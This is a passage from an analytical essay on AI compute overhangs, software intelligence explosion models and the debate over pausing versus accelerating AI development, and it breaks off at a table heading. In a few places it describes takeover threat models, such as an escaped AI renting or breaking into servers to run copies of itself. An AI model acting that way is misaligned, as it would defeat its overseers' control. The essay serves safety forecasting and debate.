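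Agents and reasoning models also use more tokens per task than earlier chatbots did. Ojha estimates in *The Compute Crunch*, a newsletter article, that an agent uses 10 to 100 times as much compute as a chatbot for the same user, though the estimate is rough and the article gives no method. R&D World also reported that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, uses more tokens to reach its higher scores. If a copy needs 100 times as many tokens as a person doing the same work, the 1.4 million copies would do the work of 14,000 people.

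Token counts can be misleading, as OpenAI's traffic shows. According to Ojha, outside developers' use of its models grew from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in around five months. The later rate is 250 million tokens a second, equal to the output of 25 million copies at 10 tokens a second each. But much of this traffic is probably text that the models read rather than write, and a great deal of the rest is work that no one would have paid a person to do.

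Customers also use many of the chips that could run copies. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, wrote in April that several frontier developers had told him they were worried they hadn't bought enough compute, because demand had grown faster than they expected. A developer that used these chips for its own projects would have to turn away paying customers. But many of the chips already run an older model, which the developer can replace with a new one by updating the software. The new copies would then be working for customers. Customer demand therefore limits the number of copies the developer can use for its own projects more than it limits the total number of copies.

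Karnofsky considered the opposite case, in which people allow human-level AI only a small part of the world's computing power. He quoted Shulman's description, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped its owners' control could rent or break into servers and run copies of itself on them. Chips that are busy serving customers leave less computing power for the copies.

### How many copies developers run for themselves

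In February 2026, FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two, AI would expand each leading American developer's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. By August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reported figures the company published in September. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

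A shortage of chips alone can't explain why there are only 30,000 agents. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the lower efficiency in the calculation above, each could run about eight copies, for a total of around 10 million, so the agents on the platform are 0.3% of that number. The comparison is rough, because real agents keep long records and may need far more compute than the calculation assumes, and Anthropic also uses its chips for experiments, training and customers. Anthropic monitored more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from this platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, so an agent isn't equivalent to a copy that runs continuously. Agents probably spend some of that time waiting for programs to run.

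OpenAI's use of agents has risen even more steeply. Willison (2026) reproduced a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the sharp increase from late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, reports from OpenAI's data that the company's researchers get 3.1 working days of agent time for every eight-hour shift. That is equivalent to a few assistants per researcher, while theories about what happens next assume hundreds.

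### Copies that improve their own software

A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that a million more workers would be a small addition to a world of eight billion people. Another doubted that copies combine into something smarter, since a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 don't add up to a much better model. devrandom replied that the copies could cooperate better than people do, because what one learns can be distributed to all the others as an update, though identical copies may also share blind spots. The number of copies matters much more if they do AI research, because each leading developer has only a few thousand people, and a hundred thousand able researchers would multiply that workforce many times over.

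Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the possibility of a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress speeds up without additional chips. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether each improvement speeds up research more than the loss of easy discoveries slows it.

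Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts numbers on this. Its starting point is a system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is 30,000 AIs doing as much thinking as 900,000 people, which is within the 1.4 million copies that the sum above gives at a tenth of the ideal efficiency. The model holds compute constant and has three main inputs:

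- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once these systems take over. The estimates range from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The return to software research, r, measures how much further progress a given increase in research effort brings. It ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limit is how much more efficient software can become. The range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and much of it is guesswork.

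The model assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so after an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. The time for each later doubling is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is smaller when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If p is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes about 9% longer, and the explosion fizzles out. In the model r also falls as software nears its limit, so every acceleration eventually ends.

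Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, and measured the results in years of progress at the recent rate, counting gains from both software and compute:

| Total progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These probabilities apply only if AI has already automated AI research and nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. Forethought has little confidence in the exact figures, but they are more moderate than the older forecasts. Bostrom thought the transition to superintelligence might plausibly take days or weeks, whereas Forethought doubts that progress over a whole year could be 30 times faster without an entirely new kind of AI.

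Better software also increases the number of copies. Six years of progress at the recent rate would raise effective compute a million-fold. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. At that ratio, 30,000 AIs would become 30 million on the same chips. In the classical argument, an increase that large came from decades of cheaper hardware.

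### Experiments need the same chips

The main objection is that AI systems doing research compete for chips with the experiments they run, which also weakens the classical case for a sharp takeoff. If a developer runs ten times as many of these AI researchers but keeps the same number of chips for experiments, each has a tenth as much experimental compute.

Greenblatt and Mallen discussed how much this would slow the work. From guesses and informal polls, Greenblatt estimated that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted, so ten times as many researchers would get about four times as much done. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of an AI takeoff, expected to progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, in which case ten times as many would get six times as much done.

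Both estimates concern a tenfold cut. Forethought's scenario multiplies research labour by 900, so predicting its effect from these answers requires assuming that each further tenfold cut does the same proportional harm. In the bottleneck model described earlier, this means setting σ, the ease with which labour substitutes for compute, at exactly 1. A lower value would leave many of the extra researchers idle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that an attempt to measure σ from how developers respond to relative prices was inconclusive. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive.

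Researchers could partly get round the shortage by running smaller experiments, wasting fewer runs on bugs, and choosing more carefully what to test. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. A second obstacle is that training each new generation of models takes months. Eth and Davidson think developers could use some of their gains in efficiency to shorten the runs, and when Forethought included this in its model, the overall conclusion held. Others remain unconvinced, including Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

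Greenblatt put the chance that such an explosion is feasible at roughly 50%. He argued that algorithms had been improving three- to fourfold a year while effective research labour grew only about 1.6-fold, which suggests a good return on labour. But compute also grew about fourfold a year, and nobody knows how much of the improvement it caused. This was the central objection in one reply, whose writer argued that hardware, algorithms and spending have always grown together, with hardware the slowest, and saw no reason why algorithms should start to run ahead just as AI becomes powerful.

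### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, sets out a test that developers' own data could settle. The authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human staff or compute. That happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (research gained per point of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

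The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, because multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index, the authors' measure of capability. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. The authors think even 9% is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own work and human labour is only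 one input to research. But the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% estimate would exceed. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in internal coding agents suggests, the return is lower and the threshold rises again. In a 2026 note from METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose". They did not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

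An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before, and further progress would require improving the other process. The authors expect AI to help most where it takes few resources to check whether a change worked, such as making a model run faster, and to help less with designing new kinds of network.

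The paper also estimates the research gained per point a second way, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. This factor measures how far a better model can stand in for more copies. To reach 0.15, developers would have to spend half of their research budgets on running AI researchers if the factor is 0.3, and all of them if it is 0.15. If the threshold is 7%, they would need to spend between a quarter and a half. No developer has published its share.

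## The argument turned against slowing down, and the replies

Sandberg suggested in 2010 that people who feared a sharp takeoff might try to speed up AI software development while hardware was still scarce, though he thought this would be very hard. By 2023 OpenAI had done much to speed up that development, and its chief executive cited the overhang as a reason to continue.

### OpenAI's preference for an early arrival

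In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman wrote that society could not stop the development of AGI for ever and should not want to. OpenAI would therefore release a series of gradually stronger systems, so that the public and governments could get used to each one while the stakes were still low. He wanted to minimise situations in which developers have "one shot to get it right".

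Altman was unsure how soon AGI would arrive and how fast takeoff would then be, but he and many of his colleagues thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. An early arrival seemed to make coordination easier. It also seemed to make a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be "less of a compute overhang", and a slow takeoff would give researchers more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe.

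He expected that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of their training compute. His disagreement with people who wanted a pause in 2023 was largely about when to slow down.

Readers who discussed the statement under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong post, disagreed about what he meant. One found the remark about overhang puzzling, because developers in 2023 could still spend far more on training than they did, so the scale-up overhang would be large if AGI came very soon. Another thought Altman meant that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that AGI could be ten years away for either of two reasons. It might be hard enough to take ten years of work, in which case it will probably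 need much of the better hardware. Or researchers might stop work for ten years and then finish quickly, and the hardware would by then have gotten ahead of the software. Altman's reasoning fits the second case much better than the first.

Scott Alexander offered another reading, a guess made without asking OpenAI, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If researchers have already found most of the easy improvements in method by the time an AI is somewhat smarter than people, the AI can become much smarter only with more chips, which take time to buy and are hard to buy secretly. If researchers have not found them, the AI might find them itself and leap ahead without anyone noticing. This is an algorithmic overhang. Research on efficient methods would shrink it directly, while launching products or building larger clusters would do so only indirectly.

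Alexander also pointed out that a developer who wanted society to adjust would release one system, wait for people to adapt, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to state OpenAI's case as strongly as they could, although neither of them worked there or fully accepted it. They conceded that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still. Their case was that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes, for several reasons:

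- In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier developers, all Western, and most of them acknowledged the risks. Later there might be more, with stronger commercial incentives and less caution.
- Training took so much compute that outsiders could see who was doing it. This might not remain true.
- The compute overhang was plausibly smaller than it would be later. New chip technology or a sudden inflow of capital could enlarge it, and so could a moratorium on large training runs.

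They then argued that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, regulators can respond to something that exists, and the public can learn to live with AI. It could therefore be worth giving up some months before takeoff to gain a smaller number during it. If so, the leading developer might do best to use up the available overhang itself, even though AGI would come sooner.

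Hadshar and Lintz noted that the overhang might not be smaller in 2023 if competition intensified. A commenter added that a developer controls its own speed but not whether takeoff is slow, and illustrated the choice with invented odds. In one world, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does and alignment is very hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance is 25% with acceleration and 3% without. With the other figures unchanged, acceleration is better whenever it raises the chance in the second world above 6%. The commenter had in effect assumed the conclusion by supposing that humanity would probably die without acceleration in both worlds.

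### Altman's plans for more chips

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that this contradicted what Altman had written a year earlier, because more chips would enlarge the overhang he claimed to worry about. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise close to $7 trillion, but thought that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment. He later wrote that his criticism had held up, since OpenAI signed compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

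Altman had defenders on LessWrong. One said that early investment makes progress smoother, because weaker AI systems already at work throughout the economy when AGI arrives will have used up many of the opportunities that would otherwise let it gain power quickly. An engineer who worked on AI chips said that the danger lies in idle hardware, and that if every new chip goes straight into use, developers see problems as they scale up. The engineer added that chips built for today's networks may be unable to run a very different kind of AI.

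Another reader replied with two thought experiments. If all the scientific progress of the next century happened overnight, AGI would arrive the next day and takeoff would last about a day, so hastening AGI does not always slow takeoff. If everyone hibernated for twenty years, takeoff would be just as fast as before, so delay does not always speed it up. The effect depends on which input is the bottleneck. Speeding up everything else while that input stays scarce makes takeoff slower. If the scarce input is chips, as the younger Altman seems to have believed, then chip production is the wrong thing to speed up. The first defender admitted getting carried away, and the engineer granted that the plan would make takeoff somewhat faster, but not too fast for people to respond.

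A simple calculation supports Lovely. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips triples each year, as it did in 2025, and a new programme doubles the stock at every date. The stock would then reach any given size about seven and a half months sooner. If chips were all that held AGI back, AGI would also arrive that much sooner, and the stock on that day would be the same size as without the programme. But software holds AGI back too, so it would probably arrive less than seven and a half months early, with more chips in the world than if the programme had not existed.

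The engineer was right that chips already in use for AI don't add to the scale-up overhang the way idle ones do. But those chips can be switched to running copies of a new model, so they do add to the run-copies overhang. A defender could also say that Altman changed his mind, and Lovely invited him to explain if so. A contradiction between Altman's words and his actions is evidence about how seriously he took the argument, which could still be sound.

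### The call for a pause, and Belrose's answer

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported that Musk, Wozniak and other prominent technologists had signed it. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the signatories described an "out-of-control race" between developers and asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, was then scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

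The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described a narrow request. The pause would cover only a few developers and only their largest training runs, which a compute threshold could define. Other research and the use of systems already on sale would continue. The institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. The overhang objection depends on the pause's exemptions, because chips and methods could keep improving while the largest runs were paused.

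The objection got its fullest airing in September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on pausing AI. The forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued there that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. Alignment researchers would have no models stronger than GPT-4 to study, research would move underground or to less careful countries, and a hardware overhang would make a fast takeoff more likely. The argument about overhang has four premises:

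1. While a pause lasts, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. The pause ends, because governments lift it or somebody breaks it.
3. Developers then put the better chips and methods to use quickly, and capability jumps.
4. A jump is more dangerous than a steady rise to the same level.

The conclusion that a pause does harm also requires that the added danger when it ends outweigh whatever people gain from the extra time.

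The claims about chips, how pauses end and how quickly developers catch up are empirical, and other industries provide some evidence on them. The claim that a jump is more dangerous is partly empirical too, because it depends on how much safety researchers learn from a steady series of stronger models. Weighing the case for a pause also requires value judgments. Belrose thought that a worldwide pause would need a global authority strong enough to enforce it, and that this authority could become a permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. Someone who agreed with all her forecasts but thought tyranny far less bad than extinction could still favour a pause.

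### Whether chips and methods would keep improving

Belrose expected the amount of computing a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. She pointed out that the pause proposals did not cover chip research, which she thought would be much harder to stop politically because gamers and scientists use the same kinds of chip. Even the models permitted during a pause would get stronger, since cheaper computing lets a model produce many answers, compare them and check its work.

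The longest reply on this point is a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023 and published later. Its writer argued that AI developers' demand pays for much of the progress in chips. If governments stopped the largest training runs, companies would spend less on designing chips, building factories and supplying power, and fewer people would enter the field. Each of these effects would then slow the recovery once the runs resumed.

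Several commenters doubted that demand would fall so much. They argued that Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers, and that people would keep buying chips to run existing models. Research budgets would take a few years to shrink because of existing commitments, and newcomers would stay away only if they expected the pause to last for many years. The post's writer thought the 2023 chip shortage showed that manufacturers invest cautiously during a boom and would invest even less in a pause. A critic replied that physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build factories, and that a company with little competition also profits from keeping chips scarce.

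Later figures mostly support the critics. OpenAI spent only about 7% of its 2024 compute budget on the final training runs of released models, so banning such runs would directly remove only a small part of the demand for chips. It would remove more indirectly, because developers also buy chips for the experiments that lead up to those runs, and investors fund data centres partly in the hope of better models. A pause on only the largest runs would probably slow the chip industry without stopping it.

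At Belrose's own rate, a doubling every two and a half years, cheaper chips would also contribute little during a short pause. Compute per dollar would rise by 15% over the six months that the letter asked for. Even the 16-fold increase after ten years is less than two years of growth in frontier training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Most of a large overhang would have to come from better methods, more chips and bigger budgets.

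### How a pause ends, and how fast developers catch up

Belrose doubted that governments would lift a pause carefully and gradually. She expected countries outside the agreement to keep working, and their progress to set a deadline for the others to resume. The timing would then become a political dispute with little connection to the state of safety research. She accepted that a slow phase-out would reduce the jump in capabilities, but thought it could not remove it, since the hardware available to developers would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. If the pause never ended, the overhang would do no harm, but she feared that a permanent pause would bring a global tyranny.

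Her opponents did not have to show that a pause would end well. The LessWrong writer noted that if superintelligence would have arrived during the pause, people get more time however clumsily it ends. The benefit therefore depends on how likely AI was to become dangerous within those years. Gloor added that slowing AI too late is worse than slowing it too early. A government that acts too late can't undo the damage. If it acts too early, when truly dangerous systems are still more than a decade away, companies that evade the rules can't yet build anything catastrophic. He also thought restrictions didn't have to mean a freeze followed by unrestricted development, since a commission of experts could authorise individual training runs and the legal limit could rise over time.

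Whatever the rule, an overhang matters to safety researchers only if developers use it up faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. The LessWrong writer noticed that many people who make the overhang argument already expect the dangerous period to be short, perhaps a couple of years. A pause would shorten that period substantially only if developers used up the whole overhang in a few months, or a year at most. The writer thought this unlikely, because many of the steps have to happen in order. Companies must make chips before they can install them, and researchers must see the results of one large training run before they plan the next.

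The period after GPT-3 supports the writer, since developers took nearly three years to train a model with 65 times as much compute. But some of that delay came from executives who did not believe in scale, and that doubt would not hold them back after a pause. A commenter who accepted much of the post still thought that pausing only the largest models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because research would continue almost as before and smaller companies could use the time to catch up with the leaders' methods and then race them. Another commenter multiplied gains from chips, methods and spending, and estimated that a training run could be 32,000 times larger after only three years. That estimate depends on guesses about each factor, but a smaller jump would also worry Belrose.

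Gloor had a different reply to people who want faster training now so that takeoff is slower later. It relies on his earlier distinction between a ramp-up phase and a ramped-up phase. Suppose, for illustration, the most a developer would ever spend buys a training run of 10^29 FLOP, and AGI takes 10^27. When AGI arrives, the leading developer can still do a run 100 times larger. If everyone had hurried, AGI would have come sooner, and the leader could still have scaled up by about the same factor. Now suppose AGI takes more than 10^29 FLOP. Developers must then reach their spending limit and wait for chips to get cheaper, so no one has money in reserve when AGI arrives, and takeoff is slower. Hurrying can help only in this second case, because it brings the end of the ramp-up closer.

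Anyone who opposes compute limits on these grounds must therefore be confident that AGI won't arrive during the ramp-up, or must accept a worse outcome if it does in exchange for a better one if it doesn't. In 2023, Gloor thought neither position was easy to defend. His reply still has force in 2026 because the ramp-up isn't over. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. But Epoch AI projects that the leading developers will run into the limits of the world's chip supply in roughly five years. The case for hurrying is therefore stronger for someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s than for someone who expects it before 2030.

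### Whether a quick rise is worse than a steady one

Belrose feared a jump because engineers make complicated things safe by testing them and fixing what goes wrong. If each AI is only a little stronger than the last, developers can test it with the help of well-understood older models. After a jump, they might face a system much cleverer than any of its overseers and have no chance to correct it. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden takeoffs.

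Belrose saw the years before GPT-3 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers then had no general AI to study, so they worked on theory and toy problems, and she considered the results close to useless. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions. But researchers in 2023 had GPT-4 and would have kept it under a pause on larger models, so the comparison with the years before 2020 exaggerates what they would lose. The disagreement is mainly about how much they could still learn from GPT-4. Belrose thought that developers could already align it pretty well, which would leave little to do.

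Altman sent Nate Soares of MIRI a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* before it appeared, and Soares later published his comments. Soares wrote that if progress in AI capabilities stopped immediately, there would be many years' worth of alignment work to catch up on, such as finding out what happens inside the networks. He agreed with Altman that developers should avoid having only one chance to get AGI right. But he didn't believe that releasing a series of weaker systems would prevent that, because he expected a sharp change that had little to do with how companies release their products. The policy looked to him like a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. Altman changed some wording before publication, but Soares thought he had not engaged with their main disagreements.

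Working researchers seem to have been divided. Those who talked to Alexander said they already had enough to do with existing models and would rather understand them before the next generation came out. They thought better models would help, but not overwhelmingly. One of them thought the argument for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Gloor suggested a survey. He guessed that most alignment researchers would call GPT-3 a significant step and would expect later models to make their work more valuable. But he expected some disagreement about how much more, and would have been surprised if a majority thought it too early for extra time to help much. He also doubted that AI systems would help much with the hardest part of alignment, since he expected them to speed up the most easily automated tasks first.

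Soares and Yudkowsky answered the overhang argument directly in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they called the proposed race suicidal, because nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want. They made several separate points:

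- Intelligence probably has thresholds, so a steady growth in compute could still bring a change too quick to adapt to, as the rise of humans was for other animals.
- An AI that needs much of the world's computing power could be clever enough to design better algorithms and chips, and soon there might be a thousand AIs thinking much faster than people. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, and a person about as much as a large light bulb, so there is a lot of room for improvement.
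- If training takes far more computing than running, the training chips become free as soon as the run ends, and developers can use them to run large numbers of copies.
- A rapid series of ever-smarter AIs is a poor way to teach engineers the discipline they need, and alignment work includes steps that must follow one another.

Of the objections to Altman's position, the point about training chips is the hardest to answer, because a developer that races to use every chip for training reduces the overhang from scaling up training runs but increases the overhang from running many copies of the trained model.

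The comparison with the light bulb is weaker. It shows that physics allows far more efficient intelligence, but not that an AI could soon work out how to achieve it, and research that needs experiments would compete for the same chips. Yudkowsky and Soares also called the argument "practically a non sequitur", saying that growing more AIs doesn't solve alignment. Careful defenders such as Hadshar and Lintz claim only that researchers would have more time with powerful systems before the most dangerous ones arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this time is worth much, so the dispute comes back to how hard alignment is. They also dismissed Altman's use of the argument as an excuse, and said his later rush to build computing hardware showed it was hollow.

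### Trading time now for time later

Several safety researchers had worried about overhangs before OpenAI's statement, and some of them still thought that AI was moving too fast. Shah had written that slowing AI would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over, because overhangs in compute and algorithms would grow. Christiano had defended research that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. He argued that if researchers avoided such work, people would underestimate AI for longer, and change would be more abrupt when they realized their mistake.

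The AI safety company Conjecture attacked both arguments in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published in the same month as Altman's statement. It argued that nobody can remove an overhang in what models can do without discovering new abilities, which itself speeds up AI. Its example was *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. For some years, only a small circle knew the technique. When it became public, developers trained models to use it, and the models improved significantly. Conjecture thought the technique's obscurity had usefully slowed progress. Because developers already gain money and prestige from more capable AI, the company wanted a much higher standard of proof from anyone who claimed that advancing it was good for safety.

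Conjecture also drew a graph in which a small advance today compounds into a much earlier catastrophe. Shah objected that under steady exponential growth, a small advance moves the date by a small, fixed amount. If capability doubles every year and a discovery adds 10%, dangerous AI arrives about seven weeks earlier, whether it was two years away or twenty. The effect could be larger if the advance attracted money and so led to further advances. One commenter argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and if nobody spends more, or learns more, because it closed early. Both conditions are hard to establish beforehand.

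Christiano's reply to Conjecture put the trade in numbers, which apply to a delay as well:

net gain from a one-year delay = 1 − (g × v)

Here g is the fraction of a delay that developers make up through faster progress later, and v is the value of a year near the end compared with a year now. Christiano thought it plausible that advancing AI by a year brings later milestones forward by only half a year, because budgets, chips and training new researchers also take time. If g is 0.5 and a late year is worth two present ones, a delay gains nothing. If a late year is worth five, a one-year delay is a net loss equal to a year and a half now. He thought late years are worth significantly more, since safety research becomes far more useful when dangerous systems are close. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed the same fraction, with a six-month pause giving up three months later.

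Even so, Christiano concluded in 2023 that faster progress was probably doing net harm. He thought it would have been better if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because by 2023 the easy gains would have been used up, training runs would have been growing more slowly, and the world would have had longer to respond. But he guessed that progress had turned from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. In his view, the overhang therefore reduced the benefit of slowing down but did not cancel it. He said he might change his mind if the most useful safety work turned out to begin only with much stronger models.

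The value of g is an empirical question, and a researcher at AI Impacts offered some early evidence. Christiano supposed that technology follows an underlying trend, so an unusually early advance is followed by slower progress until the trend catches up. Alternatively, each advance may simply add to the last, so progress continues at its usual rate from the new level. In a dataset on AI and other technologies, large advances appeared to have no effect on the later rate of progress. If the same is true of a pause, developers would resume at the old pace and recover none of the lost progress, so g would be zero. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right, and called the work very preliminary because the dataset was small and the team had not done any rigorous statistics.

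## Estimates of how large a jump would follow a pause

The size of the jump after a pause depends on Christiano's fraction g, the share of a delay that developers later make up. Stein-Perlman's 2023 post for AI Impacts describes two models of a restart that mark the ends of g's range, which is 0 if progress resumes at its old rate and 1 if developers catch up fully. He expected something in between and set out four considerations: how far developers can catch up, how the rule ends, how much AI progress feeds on itself, and how bad a delayed but rapid rise would be. The first three bear on the size of the jump, and Belrose and her critics were arguing about the fourth.

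### What decides whether developers catch up

Stein-Perlman suggested imagining that somebody had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, developers lacked only compute, and they could make up for a pause by using more chips afterwards. If it would have been much weaker, they also lacked methods, data and engineering skill. The second seems more likely. OpenAI's scaling laws for language models came out only in 2020, and in 2018 researchers had not yet found the rule for dividing compute between model size and data that Gundlach's team credits with a 3.7-fold gain. But a pause on only the largest runs would let researchers keep working on such problems, so developers would be better prepared after it than they were in 2018.

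How the rule ends matters just as much. A cap could expire or end automatically when some condition is met. A court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it because attitudes had changed or a rival country seemed threatening. Stein-Perlman thought a sudden end was plausible but far from inevitable. He advised anyone designing a cap to decide in advance what comes after it, and he preferred rules that don't end abruptly, such as safety audits of training runs.

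A pause in only one country is especially vulnerable to a rival's progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow and copy the Americans. It concludes that America could slow down considerably and keep its lead. But a complete two-year halt in America alone would probably last longer than either lead, and the government might then lift it in a hurry.

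The remaining consideration lowers g. AI products earn money that pays for more chips, attract researchers, produce useful data and help to write the next system's code. Developers also learn by doing, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a company that did one of 10^27 the year before. A pause interrupts all of this, and Stein-Perlman inferred that full catch-up was even less realistic than it first appears. A pause would interrupt less now than in 2023, because today's models would keep earning money and writing code.

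### A two-year halt

Suppose governments everywhere forbid training runs larger than today's largest for two years, then lift the ban all at once. Assume training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, the trend since 2020, and that better methods give a threefold gain each year, near the low end of the estimates for language models. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, so the rest of the fivefold growth comes from bigger budgets.

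If companies keep buying chips and researchers keep working, the first run after the pause could have this much more effective compute than the last one before it:

5² × 3² = 25 × 9 = 225

If budgets stay frozen at their old level while chips and methods improve, the factor is 1.5² × 3², or about 20. If factories stop making AI chips and researchers stop improving methods, the factor is close to 1. Developers could still scale up after such a total freeze, because they already have chips for runs several times larger than Grok 4's and the freeze would not change this slack.

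Developers would have reached the same 225-fold increase on the same date without the pause, so the pause adds no capability. It does remove the intermediate models that safety researchers would have studied. How many it removes depends on the rule. If developers may still train new models up to the old size, they will put better methods into those models as they find them. Most of the ninefold gain then arrives during the pause, and the jump at the end is closer to 25-fold. The full 225-fold jump would happen only if the rule banned training any new frontier model.

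The estimated jump depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The Rosetta Stone paper gives a sixfold yearly gain from methods for the most capable models, which would raise the estimate from 225 to 900. The largest runs may also have grown much more slowly than fivefold a year since mid-2025. If they only doubled each year, the jump would be 4 × 9 = 36. The figure of 36 would understate the room for a jump, though, because the world's stock of AI chips was tripling each year.

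### How quickly the jump could happen

A 225-fold gain is two years of ordinary progress at these rates, and Belrose's fear was of a rise too quick for anyone to test and correct. The useful quantity is therefore speed. If P is the length of the pause and d is the time developers take to catch up, progress during the catch-up runs at this multiple of its normal speed:

speed = 1 + (g × P) / d

For a two-year pause:

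| Time spent catching up | Full recovery (g = 1) | Half recovered (g = 0.5) |
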